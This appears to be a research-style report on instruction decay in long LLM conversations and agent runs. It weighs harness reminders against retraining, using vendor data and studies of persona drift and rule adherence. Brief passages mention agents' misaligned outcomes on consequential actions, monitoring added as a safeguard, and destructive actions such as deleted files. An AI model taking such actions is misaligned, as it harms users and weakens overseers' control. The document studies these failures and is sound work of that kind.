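|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 91.1% |

The share of violating messages fell from 14.8% to 3.3% between the May and June updates. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna then replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, and Sol's share was 9.9%. OpenAI calls Sol's worse result statistically significant. These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its models handled badly. But they show that an improvement in one release may not carry over to the next.

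OpenAI reports that Astra, the strongest model in its September results, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations about self-harm, emotional reliance and other mental health problems. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna showed no statistically significant change from their predecessors.

None of these scores measures decay directly, because each is an average over all the model's messages in a conversation. A model that fails evenly throughout could get the same score as one that fails only near the end. The October 2025 figure comes from a different test, so it can't serve as a baseline for the later ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, objects that OpenAI's mental health scores count only policy violations, when the more important question is whether the reply helps or harms the user.

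OpenAI's May 2026 announcement, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, is even harder to interpret because it gives no starting rates. It reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. If these are relative improvements, a 50% gain could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

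According to the same announcement, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up over a conversation, and also began adding safety summaries to the model's context. These are short notes about relevant earlier conversations. They carry facts from other chats, so they aren't reminders in this report's sense, but OpenAI evidently did not rely on training alone.

The August card also reports that Sol did worse in the simulated self-harm conversations, yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users. Safeguards in the product may have made up for a weaker model, which is what critics of reminders worry about. Alternatively, the live trial may have been too insensitive to detect the change. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that only about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and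 few of them behave like a simulated user who is trying to make the model fail. OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy.

### Whether cheap patches delay repairs

The incentive premise sounds plausible, since a developer who can stop most complaints with a reminder has less reason to press for retraining. But it is a claim about what companies do, and in the arguments described above, the critics give no evidence that work on training has slowed because reminders were available.

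OpenAI's 2026 publications suggest the opposite. In July, OpenAI reported that its models had become worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training for this ability produced a model that "remained aligned through longer rollouts". It gave no figures for the improvement. OpenAI chose to train the model even though it was also adding a monitor as an external safeguard. Similarly, it did not rely only on its confirmation policy, which cut Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. It also trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, and Astra's rate without the policy was 3.4%.

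Researchers have also continued to work on training. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), a September paper on how earlier turns affect later ones, cites one method that uses reinforcement learning to reduce losses in multi-turn conversation and another that uses distillation, in which a model learns from a model's outputs. In *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, McAteer (2026) argues that models keep absorbing the harness's functions into their weights. If so, harness patches may show developers what to train next.

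This evidence can't rule out the premise, because training might have advanced faster without reminders. It also comes mostly from a company that trains its own models. Companies that rent models can only report problems to the provider or switch providers, and reminders could well make them less likely to do either.

Reminders might also slow repairs because the people who train models would see fewer failures, even if they were just as motivated to fix them. According to OpenAI's July account, staff turned failures from internal use into new tests and found that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. If a reminder prevents a lapse, staff can't turn that lapse into a test. Harness logs could supply the missing information, but a company that rents its model would have to share them with the provider.

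## The case for reminders as temporary support

Some developers agree with the critics that instruction decay is a weakness of the model, and with the defenders that a reminder is a reasonable response to it. But they think a reminder is justified only while it compensates for that weakness, so the developer should test it again whenever the model changes and remove it once it stops helping. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a guide for people who build agents, reduces this to the question "what can I stop doing?"

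Short reminders are cheap, so saving money is a weak reason to remove one. A better reason is that a reminder can do harm when the model would have acted well without it, which the earlier calculation assumed away. Let *h* be the share of otherwise sound steps that a reminder spoils. As before, *f* is the share of steps that would go wrong without reminders and *r* is the share of those that a reminder puts right. If the reminder appears at every step, the share of good steps changes by

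*f* × *r* − (1 − *f*) × *h*

Suppose *r* is 80% and *h* is 4%. A model that goes wrong on 40% of steps without the reminder gains about 30 percentage points from it, while a model that goes wrong on 2% loses about 2 points. The reminder breaks even when *f* is *h* / (*r* + *h*), or about 5% here. These figures are invented, but they show how an unchanged reminder can go from useful to harmful as models improve.

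### The task list in Claude Code

Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, describes a similar case in Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026). When the product launched, Claude needed a written to-do list to stay on track, so the team gave it a tool, TodoWrite, for adding items and ticking them off. Claude still often forgot what it had to do, so the team had the harness insert a reminder of its goal every five turns.

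The reminders led later models to treat the list as fixed, even when they recognised partway through a job that the plan should change. Opus 4.5 had also become much better at using subagents, and those subagents needed a way to coordinate. The team replaced TodoWrite with a Task tool that lets subagents share updates and lets the model alter or delete entries.

Shihipar gives no figures. He does not claim that the later models had stopped forgetting their tasks, or say when the five-turn reminders ended. He explains the change by saying that the list had become a constraint and that subagents needed something else. Both could be true even if the later models still sometimes forgot things.

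Anthropic (2026) made a stronger claim on 14 August, when it announced in Claude Code's changelog that the task-list tools, old and new, would no longer be available by default on Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and newer models. In the current documentation, Anthropic explains that newer models "track multi-step work without a written todo list". Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models keep the tools. The tools are also off by default for any model Claude Code doesn't recognise, so a weak model under an unfamiliar name loses the list unless the developer knows to switch it back on.

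Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.233 Major Update*, compares an agent with and without the task tools on one short task. Without them, the agent finished in five turns instead of seven, and the cost fell by about 20%, from $0.405 to $0.323. But this comparison can't show whether the agent would lose track of a long task.

A to-do list also differs from a standing rule because the agent has to complete each item only once, whereas a rule such as running the tests after every edit applies throughout the task. An agent could finish everything on its list even if it had stopped running the tests.

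### The shorter system prompt

Shihipar describes a larger removal in Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026). The team cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations".

Many of the deleted passages were firm rules that suited most but not all requests. The old prompt told Claude to write no code comments by default and to keep any comment to one short line, while the new one tells it to match the surrounding code. Transcripts of Anthropic's own use had also shown the system prompt, the user and other instruction files contradicting one another within a single request, so Claude had to work out which to follow.

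According to Shihipar, earlier Claude models could need repeated instructions, or be more likely to follow instructions at the end of the context than at the start. The old system prompt therefore repeated some guidance from the descriptions of individual tools, and the team found that it could cut the duplicates.

This remark is the part of the account closest to instruction decay, but it concerns repeating an instruction in the system prompt and the tool descriptions, which both come before the conversation. A model that no longer needs that repetition may still stop following the instruction fifty turns later.

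Anthropic did not make the same cut for every model. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu explained that each model now has its own system prompt and that older models still get the full version. This fits the idea of matching support to what a model can't do. Willison pointed out that relying on the model's judgement doesn't work for developers who also want to use cheaper models.

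OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* similarly tells developers to state each instruction once. It reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding tests while cutting total tokens by 41–66%. OpenAI calls these ranges directional, and they don't isolate the effect of repetition, because its advice on leaner prompts also covers removing examples and simplifying tool descriptions. The guide does warn that a model told several times to "ask first" may seek approval for safe actions that it was supposed to take by itself.

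### Removing one component at a time

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Anthropic, March 2026) gives the general principle behind these changes, which is that every component of a harness "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". That assumption may be wrong from the start or go out of date as models improve.

One such component dealt with Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up work early as it approached what it treated as its context limit. Anthropic's engineers had the harness clear the context and start a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behaviour, so the author dropped these resets. *Agent Harness Design* and a later Anthropic post introducing its hosted agents both retell this but describe the behaviour as gone. The difference matters because whether to remove support depends on how often the failure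 still happens.

The author's harness built whole applications from a prompt of a few sentences. A planner expanded the prompt into a specification, a generator wrote the code one feature at a time in stages called sprints, and an evaluator clicked through the running application to look for faults. In a test with Opus 4.5, the full harness cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, but it produced a game the author could play. The single agent's game didn't respond to input.

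To make the harness cheaper, the author first cut it back radically while also trying some new ideas. The results got worse, and the author had trouble telling which of the original parts had mattered. The author then removed one component at a time and checked how each removal affected the finished application.

Opus 4.6, which came out during this work, made the sprints unnecessary. The generator worked coherently for over two hours without them while building a music production program. The planner stayed because without it the generator started coding too soon and built an application with fewer features.

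The case for removing the evaluator was less clear. It had become unnecessary overhead on tasks that Opus 4.6 handled reliably alone, but on harder parts it still caught faults, such as a record button in the music program that switched on and off without capturing any sound. The author kept the evaluator but ran it after the build instead of after every sprint.

A developer could test a reminder by removing it, rerunning the same sessions and comparing adherence. *Using GPT-5.6* recommends this procedure for groups of instructions, examples and tools. The evaluator's case suggests that the comparison should include hard sessions, since a reminder that makes no difference over ten turns may help over a hundred.

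The procedure can mislead when two reminders have the same effect. Suppose a harness repeats, every ten turns, the rule about running tests, and also sends a message whenever it detects an edit without a test run. Removing either one may change nothing, because the other still prompts the model. A developer who tests each removal against the full harness could conclude that both are useless and delete both. Testing every combination would expose the problem, but eight reminders have 256 combinations. It takes far fewer tests to leave the first reminder out once its removal has proved harmless, and then test the next removal against the reduced harness. That test would show that the second reminder is needed.

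### How far the evidence reaches

Anthropic's coding evaluations may provide little evidence about instruction decay. Wu told Willison that the team mainly optimises for capability, meaning whether Claude fixes the bug and passes the tests when given a complete task description and the full codebase. Such a task need not involve a long conversation or any standing rules. An agent could still pass if it had stopped running the test suite after each edit. The team is also building tests of behaviour, such as whether Claude stops after two of five parts to ask if it should continue, but Wu said that these don't yet cover everything.

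Anthropic's tests have missed a loss before, even in coding ability. On 16 April 2026, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. While investigating user complaints, staff ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the new line in place. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April and promised to run broad tests on each model for every later change to the system prompt, so the July cut was presumably tested more thoroughly.

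Small losses take many runs to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in success from 80% to 77%, a tester needs about 2,900 independent runs with the change and as many without it. Rare failures are even harder to detect. Shihipar writes that some of the old constraints were meant to prevent worst cases such as deleted files. If a rule had prevented one destructive action in every 10,000 sessions, 3,000 test sessions without it would have only about a one in four chance of including such an action.

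Most of this evidence also comes from one company writing about its own product, with an interest in presenting its newest models as needing less help. Outside research partly supports the view. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested agents on machine-learning engineering. Weaker models benefited from a harness that searched through a tree of candidate solutions, while stronger models did as well or better in a plain single session. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) cites work in which prompting strategies became less useful, or even harmful, for stronger models.

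However, *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that explicit planning with task lists still gave small gains to Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The kind of support that Anthropic switched off for its newest models may therefore still be useful for other models. All these findings concern planning, search and prompting in general, so they are only indirect evidence about reminders of standing rules.

Anthropic hasn't stopped using reminders either. According to its changelog, Claude Code changed how it sends harness reminders to Sonnet 5 in July, and in August it began putting notices about background tasks between turns into the same reminder format. Like OpenDev's error messages, these notices contain new information, so even a better model would need them. The case for removal applies to reminders that repeat what is already in the context, presumably including the long-conversation reminder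 in Anthropic's chat apps.

New models can also need new kinds of support. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns that during longer tasks GPT-6.2 Astra can carry shorthand from its reasoning into the final answer, and offers a prompt that tells the model to write for a reader who hasn't followed the work. The March post predicts that useful harness work will move elsewhere as models improve, not shrink. Individual reminders may therefore be temporary even if developers always need some.

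To decide when to remove a reminder, people who consider reminders temporary need to measure how well each new model follows the instructions without it. The critics ask for the same measurement. Anthropic's accounts don't include it for the five-turn reminders.

Without that measurement, developers will probably keep a reminder until it causes visible trouble. An unnecessary reminder does little harm, and removing one that is still needed can bring back failures that users notice. Claude Code's developers changed their task list after seeing that it limited the model, but nothing similar alerts developers to a reminder that has merely become useless.

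## Does a reminder repair the decay or only interrupt it?

A reminder doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't make the model better at keeping instructions in its next conversation. It could still have a lasting effect on the current one. Suppose a coding agent has stopped running the tests and gets one reminder. If it then tests every edit for the rest of the session, the reminder has repaired the lapse. If it tests the next two edits and then stops again, the reminder has only interrupted the decay. Average adherence rises in both cases, so an experimenter has to measure adherence between reminders to tell them apart.

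### A student persona over 28 turns

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of reminding a model in 1,200 conversations. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with strong or moderate symptoms of ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. The student's system prompt described the symptoms, and another model played the friend. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them from the student. The researchers ran 25 conversations for each combination of model, symptom level and condition.

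After every four turns, all four models rated the student's latest behaviour on 18 items from an ADHD questionnaire. Each item scores 0 to 3, so the total can reach 54, and a falling total means the student resembles the description less. Without reminders, the average fell from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 at the seventh and last.

Two of the methods used prewritten text. Reinjection repeated the whole description of the student. The short reminder told the model in two sentences to remember the persona in its system prompt, without repeating any of it. The researchers tried each on a fixed schedule, after the second, fourth and sixth ratings, and also whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points or more from its first value. In the fifth method, a separate model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote a few sentences about which symptoms the student should show more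 or less.

| Condition | First rating | Last rating | Change per rating, from the second on | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 27.5 | 7.6 | −2.39 | |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | −1.86 | 22% |
| Short reminder, when the score moved | 26.6 | 10.6 | −1.74 | 27% |
| Reinjection, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | −1.56 | 35% |
| Reinjection, when the score moved | 26.2 | 12.9 | −1.47 | 38% |
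| Instruction written for the observed lapse | 26.6 | 18.9 | −0.32 | 87% |

Every method slowed the decline, but none stopped it. Sending reminders only when the score moved worked no better overall than the fixed schedule. It also took more of them, with a median of four per conversation for reinjection and five for short reminders, compared with three on the fixed schedule. Reinjection did somewhat better than the short reminder, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers analysed strong and moderate symptoms separately.

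The 87% figure calls for more caution than the others. The model that wrote the corrections received ratings on the same 18 items that determined the final score, so it could steer the student towards whatever the judges were scoring. The corrections also described how the student's recent behaviour differed from its earlier behaviour, which no system prompt could contain. In that respect they resemble OpenDev's specific error messages more than a restated rule. They held the score nearly steady but didn't bring it back up. Most of the 7.7 points lost in that condition were lost before the first correction.

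### What happened between the reminders

Each reminder stayed in the model's context for one reply, and then the software deleted it. The student wrote two replies between ratings, so on the fixed schedule the third, fifth and seventh ratings each covered one reply written with a reminder and one written without. The other ratings covered only replies written without a reminder.

The score held roughly steady over intervals with a reminder, and then the decline resumed. With short reminders, the score changed by −4.77 points on average over an interval without a reminder and by −0.55 over an interval with one. With reinjection, the corresponding averages were −5.19 and +0.82.

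These averages exaggerate the contrast because the intervals without a reminder include the first one, when the score falls fastest. The control conversations lost about 8 points in that interval, judging from their overall fall and their later rate of decline. If the reminded conversations lost as much in it, they lost about 3 points in each later interval without a reminder when the reminders were short, and nearly 4 with reinjection. That is still faster than the control's 2.4 points per interval over the same stretch. Part of a reminder's gain therefore seems to have disappeared in the following interval, although the control's score had less room to fall by then.

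A follow-up by Leins and colleagues avoids the problem with the first interval. They ran another 400 conversations in which the model got a reminder after each rating from the second to the sixth, so it got five reminders instead of three. Only these new conversations had a reminder between the fifth and sixth ratings, but conversations on both schedules had one between the sixth and seventh.

| Advantage of five reminders over three | At the sixth rating | At the seventh rating |
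|---|---|---|
| Short reminder | 3.4 points | 1.3 points |
| Reinjection | 4.6 points | 0.3 points |

At both ratings, the conversations on the denser schedule had received two more reminders than the others, but most of their advantage disappeared once the other group had also had a recent reminder. If reminders had a lasting effect, the two extra ones should have helped about equally at both points. The researchers ran the two schedules separately and treat the comparison as descriptive, but it is the clearest sign in the study that these reminders interrupted the decay without repairing it.

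It is less certain how far this extends to real products. If the software deletes a reminder after one reply, the reminder can affect later replies only through that reply, which stays in the conversation. Pydantic and Anthropic allow reminders to stay in the context, where their effect could last longer.

Playing a persona also differs from following a rule. The system prompt did not require the student to show the same number of symptoms in every message, so the score could fall when the conversation moved to other topics, even if the model broke no instruction. The judges were the same four models that played the student. They agreed closely with one another, but the researchers did not check their ratings against human ratings.

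### Whether the decline levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that decay levels off as a conversation grows. If so, reminders would not have to correct an ever-larger drift. At each turn, they compared the probabilities that a test model gave to the possible next tokens with those from GPT-4.1, which stood in for a model that sticks to its goal. Their measure, *D*, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ.

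They describe the change from one turn to the next as

*D*(*t*+1) = *D*(*t*) + *g*(*D*(*t*)) + *η*(*t*) − *δ*(*t*)

Here *g* is a systematic push that depends on the current divergence, *η* is random noise no larger than some limit *ε*, and *δ* is the amount that a reminder takes off, which is zero on turns without one. To estimate the systematic part, they fitted a straight line to the changes:

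*D*(*t*+1) − *D*(*t*) = *a* + *b* × *D*(*t*)

When *b* is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low. The expected change is zero when *D* equals −*a*/*b*, which the paper takes as the level where divergence settles.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated plateau was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them. Judging by their size, these numbers seem to come from an eight-turn task in which the model rewrites a passage under fixed rules on tone, length and layout while the user makes conflicting requests, such as adding a personal anecdote. Reminders came at turns 3 and 6. For Llama 3.1 70B, the estimate instead rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7.

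Suppose, as an invented example, that *b* is −0.5 and the plateau is 20.4, so *a* is 10.2. If a single reminder lowers *D* to 14, *D* rises on the next turn by 10.2 − 0.5 × 14 = 3.2, to 17.2. It then rises to 18.8 and 19.6, halving its distance to the plateau each turn. In this kind of model, *D* moves back toward the same plateau because the plateau depends only on *a* and *b*, and the reminder changed neither.

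Continued reminders can lower the average of *D* without changing its plateau. If a reminder brought *D* back to 14 every fourth turn, *D* would average 17.4 over each cycle but still rise toward 20.4 once the reminders stopped. A reminder that took 3.2 off *D* every turn would hold it at 14, but only while the reminders continued. So lower divergence in a conversation with reminders, like the 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, is not evidence of repair. A repair would have to change *a* or *b* for the turns after the last reminder.

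In the fitted equation, the distance from the plateau on the next turn is (1 + *b*) times the current distance. For Llama 3.1 70B, *b* was estimated to be close to −1 both with and without reminders, so the equation predicts that a reminder's benefit would be gone one turn later. But random scatter around a fixed level also produces a *b* near −1, even when nothing pulls the divergence back. The negative slope *b* is therefore weaker evidence of a restoring force than the paper suggests.

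For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, *b* was −2.44. With that value, each deviation would be followed by one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction, so the fitted sequence would never settle and 17.6 would not be a plateau. The estimates may be so odd because eight turns provide only seven changes to fit.

The paper's theoretical argument also contains an error. It gives this limit on the distance from the plateau *D*\*:

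|*D*(*t*) − *D*\*| ≤ *λ*^*t* × |*D*(0) − *D*\*| + (*ε* − *δ̄*) / (1 − *λ*)

where *λ* lies between 0 and 1 and *δ̄* is the average strength of the reminders. As *t* grows, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero. If the reminders outweigh the noise, the second term is negative, so the right side eventually becomes negative too. The left side is a distance and cannot be less than zero. The bound therefore fails as printed in the very case that the paper uses it to explain, where strong reminders shift the plateau downwards.

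In a second test, models played customers with a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and got reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7. Divergence averaged 6–12% lower with reminders, and a judge model's scores for how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and profile rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. Dongre and colleagues report that divergence dropped immediately after a reminder for most models, and in some cases rose again later.

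Yet the customers' divergence stayed within a narrow range even without reminders. A reminder can evidently improve a model's behaviour when there has been little decay, so improvement doesn't prove that decay came first. A plateau in divergence also doesn't guarantee a plateau in adherence. The student personas in the other experiment were still losing points at turn 28.

### Reminders after a lapse

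In both experiments, the model's earlier replies stayed in the context after a reminder. *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such replies matter and whether other changes to the context work better than repeating the instruction. It used 28 rules that a program can check, such as answering in bullet points or never using the word "green", in conversations of 10, 25 and 50 turns.

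For the comparison of remedies, the researchers wrote a history in which every reply followed the rule until five turns before the end, where they inserted one reply that broke it. The model then wrote the remaining replies itself, and the last of them decided the score. Whenever a reply broke the rule, the software applied one of five remedies:

- Repeat the rule in the next user message.
- Explain what was wrong with the reply and repeat the rule.
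- Replace the faulty reply in the history with a corrected version.
- Explain the fault, show a corrected version and repeat the rule.
- Replace the whole conversation with a summary, followed by the rule.

The table gives the share of final replies that followed the rule, averaged over the three lengths.

| Model | No remedy | Repeat | Explain and repeat | Replace the reply | Explain, correct and repeat | Summarise |
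|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 57% | 63% | 63% | 64% | 54% | 61% |
| Gemma2 27B | 46% | 78% | 77% | 52% | 73% | 79% |
| Llama3 8B | 62% | 65% | 65% | 61% | 62% | 60% |
| Llama3 70B | 80% | 84% | 86% | 80% | 85% | 79% |

Repeating the rule worked about as well as anything more elaborate. The paper's headline improvement of 79% comes from a change to the model's attention mechanism, covered in the next section. Gemma 7B did worse when shown a corrected reply than with no remedy, mostly on rules about forbidden words. The researchers suggest that repeating those words in the corrections confused it.

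The results also show what share of lapses a reminder corrects, which the redundancy argument left open. The earlier example assumed 80%, but here repeating the rule removed 58% of the misses for Gemma2 27B and only 10–21% for the other three models. All four models are old, and half of the final questions were designed to provoke a violation, for instance by asking what colour grass is when the model must not say "green". The models would probably fail some of those questions however recent the reminder was. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a reminder will usually work without testing it on sessions where the model has already lapsed.

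Reminders can help a lot in some cases. In 50-turn conversations, Gemma2 27B followed rules about style, such as how to begin or end a reply, 1.5% of the time without a remedy and 88% of the time when the software repeated the rule, so the model was clearly still able to follow them.

Robinette and colleagues also ran conversations with the rule in every user message, which is about as often as a harness can repeat it. When all the earlier replies followed the rule, Llama3 70B complied in 92% of 10-turn conversations and 85% of 50-turn ones. When all the earlier replies broke it, compliance was 76% after 10 turns and 31% after 50. Stating the rule only at the start lowered those figures to 59% and 16%, so the repetition helped, but it didn't stop the model from copying its apparent past behaviour.

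These histories are artificial, since a model that gets a reminder in every message would rarely break the rule every time. But they suggest why decay returns once a reminder is gone. The reminder adds a line to the context, but the earlier lapses remain there as examples. Canaverde and colleagues likewise found that adherence recovered when a new constraint replaced an old one, then often fell faster than it had the first time.

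Copying can also help developers. When the history contained compliant replies, Llama3 70B followed style rules it had never been given in 58% of 50-turn conversations, compared with 3% when the history was left unchanged. A reminder that arrives before the first lapse might therefore have a lasting benefit, because each compliant reply becomes an example for the next. In the persona experiment, reminders began only after the steepest part of the decline, which may have been too late for much of this benefit. An experiment that started reminders at the first turn, stopped them halfway and kept measuring would show whether the benefit lasts.

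### What recovery reveals about the failure

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* describes a conversation in which the user tells GPT-5.4 at turn 9 never to recommend a product that costs more than $50. At turn 17, the model recommends headphones for $349. If the instruction was still in the context, the model may have lost it in another sense, meaning that it could no longer state the price limit if asked. Or it may have failed to apply the instruction, meaning that it could have stated the limit but didn't use it when choosing headphones.

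Much of the evidence suggests that models fail to apply instructions they can still recall. The models Kruthof tested could nearly always restate the constraints that their proposals broke. The one apparent exception was Gemini Pro, whose restatements were only 81% accurate. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), a paper on the same experiment, shows that most of its restatements had hit a length limit, and with more room they were all correct. The models could therefore still retrieve the constraints when asked, but this doesn't prove that they had them available while writing the proposals, since a request to restate a rule is itself a strong prompt to look for it.

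The short reminder in the persona experiment supports the same conclusion. It contained nothing about ADHD, so it could help only by making the model use what was already in its context. Reinjection is less informative here because it supplies a new copy of the instruction, which a model could follow even if it had lost the original.

The same ambiguity affects the best-known result on recovery. The 22.3-point gain mentioned earlier comes from *MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024), in which models answered questions about images while following up to six formatting rules scattered through each conversation. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised adherence from 47% to 74% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 65% to 86% for GPT-4o and from 77% to 97% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epstein, Yao and colleagues conclude that the models' main difficulty was retrieving the scattered rules and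 reasoning over them, more than following them.

That conclusion fits Claude best. Repeating the list removed nearly 90% of Claude's misses, so Claude could follow almost all the rules once they were together in one place. For Gemini, repeating the list removed only half, so the other half must have had some other cause, such as rules that were hard to satisfy together. Replies also remained unreliable even with the list. When the researchers sampled four replies to each question, all four obeyed every rule 43% of the time with the list and 16% without it. These models date from 2024, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about current ones.

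Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, argues that lost compliance is not a failure of retrieval, at least in short prompts. Three models received a formatting rule along with other work, such as arithmetic problems or an article to summarise. Compliance fell by up to 19.5 points as the work increased, although the rule was visible and close by. Putting the rule under a heading and ending the prompt with a reminder to follow it raised compliance to between 90% and 100%. With five arithmetic problems, for instance, DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance rose from 72% to 100%.

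Those recoveries overstate the reminder's effect. The version with the reminder also left out the writing task that originally came with the rule, so the model had less to do. That version often scored higher than the original prompt did with no extra work added, which suggests that it was an easier prompt. In another experiment, with one to five rules at a time, Mittal compared prompts that differed only in the closing reminder. The average gains were only 1.7 to 5.8 points, and in some combinations the reminder lowered compliance, though each combination had only ten prompts.

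Mittal read 187 replies in which the model did the added work correctly but broke a rule that it had followed without that work. In 55 of them, the model followed the rule in one part of the reply and broke it in the next. DeepSeek-V3.1, told not to use commas, rewrote a sentence without any and then used two in the arithmetic that followed. o4-mini was told to end a rap with "Peace!" and write nothing after it. It ended the rap correctly but then added a summary of a news article. These were single prompts, so they aren't cases of instruction decay, but they show that a model can stop applying a rule without losing it, since it is unlikely to have lost a rule it followed a few lines earlier.

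Defenders of reminders can cite this in their favor. If the model still has the instruction and can still follow it, the harness only has to remind it at the right moment. The model needs no further training, and a sentence or two may be enough. Because the effect fades, the developer would have to repeat the reminder, as with any other routine check.

Critics can use the same evidence to argue that reminders leave the weakness in place. If a model retains a rule and can follow it, there is no obvious reason it should need repeated reminders. Critics can also ask developers to train the weakness away, using the replies a model writes just after a reminder as examples of how it should reply without one.

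## Can the decay be removed inside the model?

Critics of reminders would rather change the model itself so that it keeps following an instruction given only once. A developer with access to the model can change how it computes each reply without changing its weights, or can train it further. How well either method could work depends partly on why instructions lose their effect. The main suspected cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text.

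### How a long context dilutes an instruction

To produce each token, the model compares the current position with the text before it and gives every earlier token a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the model combines information from the tokens in proportion to them. A large model repeats this in dozens of layers, each with several attention heads that assign their own weights.

If a head weighted all tokens equally, a prompt of *P* tokens followed by *t* others would receive the share

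*P* / (*P* + *t*)

A system prompt of 1,000 tokens would get 50% of the attention after another 1,000 tokens, but only about 1% after another 99,000. This effect is called attention dilution.

Trained models don't attend uniformly, so dilution alone doesn't predict how they behave. To keep 50% of its attention on that prompt after 99,000 other tokens, a head would need to weight each prompt token 99 times as heavily as each of the others, and heads often weight tokens much more unevenly than that.

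Measured attention also departs from the simple formula. Li and colleagues tracked one head of LLaMA2-7B through 12 conversations. The system prompt's share of attention stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Under uniform attention, it would have fallen steadily with every token. They suggest that the model's own words stay close to what is already in the context, while a user's words bring in new material that competes with the prompt. They also point out that attention and adherence fell together, which doesn't prove that one causes the other.

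In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) measured more directly how much of a prompt survives. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written text, and compared the model's internal states at the same point in that text. Because the text was identical, any difference between the states had to come from the prompts. The difference shrank roughly in proportion to *t*^−*α*, so a larger *α* means faster forgetting.

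Beyond the first few layers, *α* was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones with the same design. In a late layer of Pythia-160m, a small research model, *α* rose from 0.36 before training to 0.66 after. At those rates, the untrained model keeps about 22% of the difference when the text grows 64-fold, and the trained one keeps about 6%.

Learning to predict text therefore seems to make a model forget its prompt faster. One possible reason is that recent text is usually a better guide to the next word than a distant opening. When Xiang replaced the coherent text with sentences in random order, the deep layers of the trained Pythia models retained the prompt for longer. This result fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. The models were also not trained on dialogue, and Xiang notes that a chat model may forget at a different rate.

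Xiang also proves an upper limit on the prompt's influence once the later text is fixed. For a model with *L* layers, the difference between the two internal states is at most a constant times

*P* × (*L* + ln *t*)^(*L* − 1) / *t*

which tends to zero as *t* grows. This may look like a proof that instructions must fade, but Xiang warns that the limit is uninformative at the lengths measured in trained models. It becomes informative only when *t* is much larger than *P* × *e*^*Δ*, where *Δ* is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores before the head converts them into weights. In the early layers of trained Pythia-160m, the gap was typically 17 to 18. For a 1,000-token prompt, the later text would have to run to tens of billions of tokens before the limit began to matter. Preferring the prompt's tokens 99 to 1, as in the example above, takes a gap of only 4.6. The mathematics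 therefore leaves room for a model that keeps its instructions over any context in use today.

The theorem also leaves out influence that passes through the text. A model told to answer in French writes French, and its later replies continue in the language of the earlier ones. When Xiang let models write freely, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the text after 512 tokens with 81–84% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. It could no longer detect differences in detail, wording or genre. Robinette and colleagues similarly found that compliant replies in the history led models to keep complying.

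### Forcing attention back to the instruction

If the instruction gets too little attention, a developer can raise its attention scores inside the model. Xiang did this by adding a bonus, which grows with the length of the context, to the score of each prompt token. At half strength, the bonus multiplies each prompt token's weight by about the square root of (*P* + *t*)/*P*. In the uniform example with 99,000 later tokens, that is a factor of 10, which raises the prompt's share of attention from 1% to about 9%.

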